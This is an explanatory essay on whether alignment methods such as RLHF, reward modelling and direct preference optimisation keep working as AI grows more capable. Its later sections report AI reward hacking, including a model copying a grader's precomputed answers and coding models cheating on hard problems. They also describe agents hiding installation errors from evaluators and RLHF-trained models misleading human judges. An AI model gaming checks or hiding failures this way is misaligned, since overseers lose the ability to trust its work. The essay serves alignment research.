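# How alignment methods that were meant to scale uncovered their own hidden assumptions

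## What does it mean for an alignment method to scale in principle, and what counts as a hidden assumption?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it is organized into agendas, which are research programmes that each pair a method with a reason to expect it to work. For simple tasks, that reason can be experience, since people can usually recognize and correct bad answers. Some agendas also include an argument, made in advance, that the method will keep working once AI systems are more capable than the people overseeing them, when experience may come too late or mislead. In several well-known agendas, an important premise of that argument went unnoticed or unexamined until an experiment or counterexample showed its importance.

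### Networks, rewards and human feedback

The systems at issue are neural networks, long calculations that turn input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains that each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The numbers the units produce between input and output are the network's internal activations. They change with each input while the weights stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of the network can record them, though interpreting them is a research field of its own. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers some measure of error. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so they can't be looked up afterwards.

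Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, suits tasks that have no reference answer to copy. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The rules of a board game determine the score, but a task like "write a helpful reply" has no such rules. Hanada notes that having people grade every attempt is slow and expensive, and that the same person may grade the same reply differently on different days.

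Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by training a model to stand in for the person. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces RLHF from Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained robotic and Atari-playing agents on human choices between pairs of behaviors, to InstructGPT, which scaled the method up to large language models in 2022. For language models, people first write example replies, which the model learns to imitate. People then compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score replies so that its scores match those choices. The language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

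Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. The scoring rule sets the predicted probability that people prefer y to a rival reply y′ at σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. Only differences between scores matter, so the human judges don't need to keep to a consistent absolute scale.

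### Where human judgement runs out

RLHF relies on people being able to judge behavior they could not produce themselves. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person who could never control the robot's joints well enough to perform one can still see whether it landed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two cases in which this kind of judgment fails, when a system works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Hanada adds that a judge who cannot follow the answers may mark down a correct one or reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

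Training on human approval removes only the errors that judges notice, so the remaining errors concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Using another AI system as the judge does not remove the problem, because the AI judge has biases of its own. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor for that reason.

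In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying, to 416 people. Committees of three people working without help got 62.5 per cent right, and the AI got 65.3. The researchers had picked tasks on which models do badly, so this near-tie is weak evidence about how people and AI compare in general. When committees saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, they did better on questions that Sonnet had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6 per cent, against 36.7 without help. The comparison was observational, so the help may not be the whole cause, but overseers are most needed on the questions that the AI gets wrong.

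The same study shows why experimenters need a baseline, a simpler alternative that a new method has to beat on the same task. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between a human answer and an AI answer. Their baseline was whichever of the two sources did better alone. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below that baseline. Without this comparison, some of the rules would have looked like adequate oversight.

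Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work too complex for them to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found progress in limited settings and no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. These methods therefore have little track record, and the case for them rests on arguments.

### Scaling in principle, as against working so far

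In *Scalable AI control*, published on Arbital, Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and debate, calls a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. He gives two examples that fall short. In the first, a user presses a button that rewards a learning system whenever it does a task well. This works while the system is weak. But a world-class party planner trained this way would learn to produce plans that look good to the user, and a capable enough system might find that deceiving or threatening the user also gets the button pressed. The second example is a car that learns to drive by copying a human. It never turns against anyone, but its driving stays at roughly human level however good the learning gets, and it copies even the fraction of a second that people take to react to brake lights.

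Every success so far came from a system too weak to exploit the button, so more successes like these would not show whether the method works on a system that can. A method is scalable in principle when someone has argued in advance that it will keep working when the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it. That argument may be unsound, and a method may turn out to scale even if nobody has made one.

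Christiano attached two qualifications. First, systems can become more capable in different ways, such as through faster computers or better optimisation, so one has to say which kind of progress a method should handle. Second, a method can require some extra work as systems improve. One that makes each new system one per cent harder to deploy scales well enough for his purposes, but one that depends on somebody later discovering an unknown insight does not. He also proposed a test for methods that rely on reward, which is to imagine a system that always picks the output with the highest possible reward and ask whether the method would still work. The test is meant to expose techniques "predicated on implicit assumptions about the limitations of our systems".

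### Finding an answer and checking one

Some of the arguments use complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It makes precise the idea that the AI can do things the overseer cannot. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a function that represents what people truly want is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. The question is how people can still make sure that the AI computes it. Four classes of problem come up in these arguments.

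P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking whether a name appears on a list is one example. Problems in P stand for what the overseer can work out alone.

For a problem in NP, finding an answer may be very hard, but a "yes" answer has a proof that is easy to check. Suppose a banquet has two hundred guests, ten tables and a long list of feuds, and the host wants to know whether any seating plan keeps every pair of enemies apart. Finding such a plan could mean searching through an astronomical number of arrangements, but checking a finished plan against the list of feuds takes only a few minutes.

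MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, loosens the checking a little. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, supplies a proof. Arthur, who has ordinary computing power, checks it using random choices and accepts a small chance of error. Suppose the question is whether a long formula made of additions and multiplications has an equivalent that fits on one line. Merlin writes down a short formula, and Arthur puts random numbers into both formulas and compares the results. Formulas that aren't equivalent agree on only a small fraction of values, so after a few matches Arthur is very unlikely to be wrong.

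PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position, on a board of any size and with a limit on the number of moves. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory, but there seems to be no short proof of the answer, because a proof would have to cover every reply the opponent might try. Each of the four classes contains the one before it. Most specialists expect PSPACE to be far larger than P, but nobody has even proved that the two differ.

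Irving and colleagues used these classes as an analogy for alignment. Tasks that people can demonstrate correspond to P, and tasks that people can only judge, such as the backflip, correspond to NP. They proposed debate between AI systems as a way to reach as far as PSPACE with a judge who stays in P.

### A guarantee has an "if" in it

Hanada's notes include a theorem that a two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't specify how many units the network needs, which may be an enormous number, or whether training will find those weights. A reader who concludes that a particular network will learn a task has assumed, probably without noticing, that it has enough units and that training will find the right weights.

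An in-principle guarantee for an alignment method is a claim that the method works if certain conditions hold. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state their conditions openly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute. Their argument relies on what they call an asymptotic guarantee, in which high performance during training implies approximate alignment. Among other things, this requires that the system not avoid strategies that would earn it more reward, and that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. They also say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Even a list this open can include only the conditions its writers have thought of.

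A hidden assumption is a condition that the argument needs but that was unstated, stated but treated as harmless, or defined wrongly. The argument needs a condition only if some step no longer follows without it. This rules out failures caused by things like a programming error or too little data. Otherwise every failure would reveal a hidden assumption, because in hindsight one could always add "provided nothing goes wrong" to the original promise.

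The simplest kind of hidden assumption is a condition nobody wrote down. A shopkeeper might compare the cash in the till with the receipts every night, reasoning that theft will show up as a gap however many clerks she hires. Her reasoning depends on every sale producing a receipt, which has always happened, and it has never occurred to her that a clerk could take the money and skip the receipt. RLHF similarly depends on human judgements being reliable enough to learn from, yet *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures in their methods sections for how often their judges agreed with one another.

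A condition can also cause a method to fail even when it is stated openly, if its importance grows with scale. Suppose a man who has baked one good cake plans to bake ten at once, and writes "oven heats evenly" at the top of his plan. This was close enough to true for a single tin in the middle of the oven, so he gives it no more thought, and the four tins at the back burn. Irving and colleagues, for instance, said openly that their proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

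A wrong condition is perhaps hardest to spot when somebody has stated it and taken it seriously, because it seems to have been dealt with already. Suppose a furniture seller promises that a wardrobe 230 centimetres tall and 60 deep will fit in any room whose ceiling is higher than the wardrobe. A couple with a 235-centimetre ceiling build the wardrobe flat on the floor and cannot stand it up, because its diagonal, about 238 centimetres, has to clear the ceiling as it tips. The seller should have compared the ceiling with the diagonal, which is only slightly longer than the height. Something similar happened in debate research with the definition of a condition called stability.

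### Four questions and five agendas

To analyze such a history, we can ask what the agenda promised, on what condition, what exposed that condition, and what the repair assumes. In the wardrobe example, the promise was that it would fit in any tall enough room, and the condition was that the ceiling was higher than the wardrobe. Trying to stand it up showed that this condition was not enough. The repair is to compare the ceiling with the wardrobe's diagonal instead of its height. That is correct, but it assumes enough clear floor to lay the wardrobe down, which a small bedroom may not have. The last question is easy to forget because finding a repair tends to be a relief.

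Five agendas give the questions something to work on.

- Learned reward models, the core of RLHF, promise a score that can stand in for human judgement while another model trains to raise it.
- Learning from human evaluators promises to teach a system what people want, including in the situation that researchers call partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused.
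- Debate sets two AI systems to argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy.
- Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things that people have no way to check.
- Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise.

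## Does a reward learned from human preferences stay accurate when a model is trained hard against it?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest early case that a learned reward model could keep increasingly capable systems aligned. As in RLHF, the reward model learns what people want, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to achieve it. Because these steps are separate, researchers can use a more capable agent whenever reinforcement learning improves, and the claim that the method scales depends heavily on this.

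The paper states two assumptions. The first is that a reward model can learn what users intend "to a sufficiently high accuracy". The second is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which is the idea behind the backflip example.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for outcomes that are too long or too technical for people to evaluate unaided. For example, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel would need far too long to read every draft. The user therefore first trains simpler agents, by the same method, to summarise the plot, check the spelling and track how the characters develop. With their help the user can judge the drafts, and those judgements train the novel-writing agent, which could later help people evaluate something harder. The argument resembles a proof by induction. If each agent is aligned, and mistakes don't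 grow from one agent to the next, the whole chain is aligned. Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes grow.

Leike and colleagues also argued that a correct reward always exists, since one could reward the agent if and only if its entire history of behavior is acceptable. Like the approximation theorem in Hanada's notes, this argument doesn't show that training will find that reward. They acknowledged this, and added that the reward model would also have to generalise correctly.

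The phrase "sufficiently high accuracy" doesn't specify which outputs the reward model must be accurate on. Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. Training an agent against the reward model then pushes the agent toward the outputs the model scores highest, including those it overrates most. Suppose a reward model scores 999 replies in a thousand correctly and greatly overrates the other one. It will be accurate on nearly all random replies, but if someone draws a thousand replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 per cent chance that they keep an overrated reply. So the argument needs a third assumption, that a reward model accurate on ordinary outputs stays accurate on the outputs that training selects for their high scores.

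Leike and colleagues knew about this problem. They reproduced an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply. They called this kind of gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", and suggested collecting fresh feedback during training so that people could correct the loopholes. Still, they listed it as a challenge to work on, and described poor performance on unfamiliar inputs as compatible with their first assumption. Nobody knew how the problem would change with scale.

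### Measuring the decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, measured how well a learned reward holds up as a model is optimised against it. Using people would have required a very large number of judgements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), taken from the InstructGPT work, stood in for the human judges. Its score, called the gold reward, was correct by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward during the process.

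They optimised against the proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, so the language model does not change.

One riddle from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten replies. Out of a hundred, it scored a description of a tornado highest, though the gold score for that reply was much lower than the sponge's. Out of thirty thousand, the top reply was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions. The pothole's rating is also a reminder that the gold score comes from another network.

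To plot the two methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the replies the new model gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-n it works out at log n − (n − 1)/n. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence, so that d is about 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. The average gold reward R, counted from the starting model's level, then followed two simple formulas:

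- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. Both depend on the proxy, and each method has its own fitted values.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n gives a gold reward of 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, then falls back to zero, its value before optimisation, at d = 10. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout. The values of α and β are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion replies per question, and the declines in the experiments came much sooner.

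In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). When α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is about 1.4, at d ≈ 2.7, and the gold reward returns to zero near d = 7.4. The peak is sensitive to β, and halving β moves it to about d = 20 and raises it to about 5. The formula can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula is better supported. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

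Larger proxies held up better. With the language model and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the proxies barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did nothing, whereas using four times as many comparisons made a clear difference.

The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They thought a 6-billion-parameter model would exploit the proxy faster than a 1.2-billion one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same too. The larger model gained less because it started out better. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a stronger model, though the result comes from only two sizes.

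The KL penalty, the standard safeguard in RLHF against a model drifting too far from its starting point, raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. In effect, it stopped training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

### Why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues proved that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, optimizing the proxy harder wastes some of the effort but never lowers the gold reward. If the two vary equally, a reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points above average on gold, and a reply at 8 is on average at 4. In their experiments the gold reward did turn down, so either the errors had a different shape or they weren't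 independent noise.

The error may have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. Suppose the gold scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance that the error exceeds t shrinks only as 1/t⁴ (for t above 1). The average gold score is then about 1.6 among replies with a proxy score of at least 3, and 0.4 among those with a proxy score of at least 10. At a threshold of 100 it is 0.04, because practically every reply that scores that high does so through error alone.

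A KL penalty gives little protection in such a case. A model could behave exactly as before, except that one reply in a thousand has a proxy reward error of more than a million. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be at most 0.06, less than the divergence from choosing the better of two replies. Its average proxy reward would rise by more than 1,000, while its gold reward would stay the same. Real reward models are unlikely to be that bad, and how heavy-tailed their errors are is an empirical question. But the example shows that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the proxy reward is still accurate unless one also knows something about the errors.

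Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies drifting away from the ones the proxy was trained on as optimisation continues, so that rules of thumb that used to work stop working. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, so high test accuracy on familiar ones guarantees little.

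### The same curve without a reward model

If the reward model is the weak point, one option is to do without it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They have largely the same aim as RLHF but skip a complicated stage. Instead of a separate reward model, they have an implicit reward, which is high for a reply that training has made much more likely than it was at the start.

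In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three direct alignment methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far each could drift. GPT-4's judgments of the summaries stood in for the gold reward. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a loose limit on drift did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape isn't settled.

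Part of the reason is that the comparisons don't fully determine the model. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible replies, where one judge prefers the first to the second and another judge prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss is the same for a model that splits its replies evenly between those two and a model that nearly always gives the third, which nobody has judged. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of the possible replies, which leaves many unjudged replies that a model could shift toward. They also found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons barely predicted which ones wrote good summaries.

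Larger models overoptimised less here as well. The smallest started to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

### Reward hacking in current models

Much recent training replaces learned rewards with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that exploiting a check is a different mechanism from exploiting a learned reward. But a check is also a proxy, and it has to stay accurate on the answers that training favors.

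Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 frontier models multi-step computer tasks that left shortcuts open. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract certain records from a large log, but it found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. The rate of such exploits ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but went through much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. Because all of their training after pretraining differed, the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploits by 88 per cent without hurting the results.

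Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every recent coding model tested tried at least once to obtain the answer without working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. This matters because the reward modelling agenda was meant to extend to hard tasks. These results don't show that more capable models cheat more in general, and *EvalSafetyGap* declines to draw that conclusion from comparisons between models.

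### Bigger reward models, more data and stopping early

One might treat overoptimisation as an engineering problem and use a bigger reward model, collect more comparisons, and stop before the peak. The experiments give this approach some support, since β falls as the reward model grows and strong language models don't seem to overoptimise faster. The question is how much each remedy helps.

The best estimate of how much more preference data helps comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat training as picking the best of many random replies. If reply quality follows a normal curve, the best of 100 replies averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, so they can't be used to identify a reply better than the best of those. From this, Aouad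 and colleagues prove that the gain in gold reward grows no faster than the square root of log M, however the proxy is fitted. The gain also can't exceed a constant multiple of the square root of the KL divergence K, so the sensible limit on K grows only with log M.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, and about 95 per cent when the labels were noisy. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted just as well.

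Five hundred times as much data raises the square root of log M by a factor of only 1.4. If the gain depended on that term alone, doubling the gain available from 300,000 comparisons would take 300,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10²¹. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real figure would differ, but it would still be very large. A bigger reward model can get closer to the maximum gain that a given amount of data allows, but can't raise that maximum. The theory's weak spot is that it treats the quality of each reply as independent of every other, whereas a real reward model learns something about replies it never saw. The experiments also didn't use human labels or train a language model against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed language model.

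Stopping early prevents the decline but forgoes any further improvement. It also requires knowing where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they could check against a gold model at every step. A company training a chatbot has to ask people instead, which is feasible when people can tell a good reply from a bad one.

Leike and colleagues had suggested fresh feedback during training as a remedy, but it has the same requirement. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the 1.4 in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the estimate can't hold for unlimited k.

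So the repairs work where somebody can still recognise the gold reward. People have mostly been able to do this for chatbots. Overseers often lack this ability when an agent outperforms them, and recursive reward modelling was supposed to provide it. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

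Their gold model had another advantage over people because nobody was training against it. In RLHF, the language model optimises partly against the people who judge it. According to a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this training can make models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accept wrong answers more often. The same can happen when careful evaluators see only part of what the system did.

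## What does human feedback teach when the evaluator cannot see everything?

An early experiment in learning from human feedback tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched the hand on video and sometimes approved a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball (Lang and Forré, 2025, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*).

Even a reward model that copied these evaluators' judgements perfectly would have rewarded the hand for blocking the view, and more comparisons would only have taught the hand to do so more reliably. A larger reward model or more data can reduce the copying errors that cause overoptimization, but not errors in the judgements themselves. The case for RLHF therefore also requires that evaluators see everything that matters about what they judge.

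The robot hand made the problem visible in 2017, but the theory of RLHF still assumed that evaluators see everything. Under that assumption, people's choices determine the total reward of every possible course of events up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behavior. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when evaluators see only part of the events. This matters in practice because someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read.

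### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Let s be everything that happens while an AI attempts a task, and let G(s), the return, be its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. From this they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability they give to each course of events s′ that might lie behind the log. When they compare two logs, they follow the same rule as in ordinary RLHF, but use the return they expect under their belief. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then learns the following return, where the sum runs over every possible s′:

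G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The AI's reward for an attempt is the average value of everything the evaluator thinks might have happened. Two attempts that leave the same log earn the same reward, even if the AI did different things. Training raises what Lang and colleagues call J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should raise J, the average of G. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data can't fix this. The result also applies to direct methods such as DPO.

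J_obs would equal J if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI tends to behave. But training keeps changing that behavior, so the evaluator would have to keep updating their beliefs about it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate an attempt too high or too low. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is G_obs(s) − G(s) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻(s) is G(s) − G_obs(s) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to the behavior that is truly best:

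- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is higher and J_obs is higher. The AI looks better partly because it misleads the evaluator more.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is lower and J is lower. The AI corrects the evaluator's doubts at too high a price.

Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, which can look like a virtue, but it takes time from other work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

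They prove that whenever the behavior RLHF favors is not truly the best, it shows at least one of these failures. The gap J_obs − J always equals the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻. The behavior RLHF favors has a J_obs at least as high as that of the truly best behavior and a lower J, so its gap is larger. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average E⁻ must be lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

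### When hiding an error pays

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software in a user's terminal and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent should install graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that depends on them. A working CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r points, because the evaluator dislikes having failures hidden.

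If the log ends after the drivers, the agent either stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −4 − r. An evaluator who assigns probability h to a hidden failure rates this log at 1 − h(5 + r), and rates a failure they can see at −4. Hiding a failure therefore gets a higher rating than showing it when h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the evaluator must be more than 83 per cent sure that the agent hid a failure before showing it gets the higher rating. With r = 20, they need to be only more than 20 per cent sure.

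The table shows the average value of each choice for r = 1, and how evaluators with two levels of suspicion would rate it.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's choice | True value | Rating if h = 0.5 | Rating if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
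| 10% | Try, and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the agent should try it and log any errors. The less suspicious evaluator rates hiding the errors highest, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The more suspicious evaluator rates trying the installation and logging errors highest.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't help when CUDA installs only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, but this leaves the same log as trying to install CUDA, failing and hiding the errors. A less suspicious evaluator still rewards hiding errors. A more suspicious one rewards a logged attempt that will probably fail, because the log proves that the agent hid nothing, and this is called overjustification. No level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right choice here, because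 hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it never scores worse than stopping.

The second example concerns NumPy, a numerical library for Python, which by default installs silently and logs only errors. The agent can request a long log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes seeing it, which lowers the reward by r points. Suppose that the installation works half the time and r = 1. On average, installing quietly is then worth 3 points, installing with the long log is worth 2.5, and stopping after installing Python is worth 1. But a quiet success looks the same to the evaluator as not trying, while a failure shows an error, so the agent always earns more from the evaluator by stopping than by installing quietly. Stopping earns the most if the evaluator thinks silence means success with a probability above 30 per cent, and producing the long log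 earns the most if the probability is below that. For a success rate p, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The agents switched behavior exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA example and, with four exceptions, in the NumPy example. This confirms the mathematics, but real evaluators don't calculate expected returns. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

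### What knowing the evaluator's beliefs can recover

If researchers knew that evaluators believed the robot hand had grasped the ball, they could infer that the evaluators valued grasping and reward the hand for actually doing it. Lang and colleagues tested this idea by giving the learning algorithm the simulated evaluator's beliefs. In four versions of the terminal examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while the belief-aware algorithm found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck.

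The remaining failure came from the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Ratings therefore depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks the cases are equally likely, the ratings are the same whether a success is worth 10 in both cases, or 0 with errors logged and 20 with errors suppressed. An algorithm that learned the second set of values would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a correct model of the evaluator.

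Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains the changes to the return that average to zero under every belief the evaluator might form, and im Γ contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, so the ratings determine the return up to a constant. Small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the return. When some ambiguity remains, a few of the returns that fit the ratings can lead to even worse behavior than ignoring the evaluator's limited view would.

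Nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a few features that the evaluator cares about. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one block. If they notice none in the other blocks either, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities, and a learned reward might even favor vulnerabilities.

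The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator also rates one block of code whose vulnerability they notice. Suppose they give 2 points to a valid block whose vulnerability they miss, and −3 to a valid block whose vulnerability they see. A vulnerability must then be worth −5, so the first block deserves −3. To make that correction, the algorithm has to know that the evaluator missed the vulnerability. It also has to know what the code contains, which it can't tell from the rating alone.

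### Experiments with people and language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes models better or only more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences and one trained on people's judgements of this task. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

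Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. In all three set-ups, approval rose after RLHF but correctness barely changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
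|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

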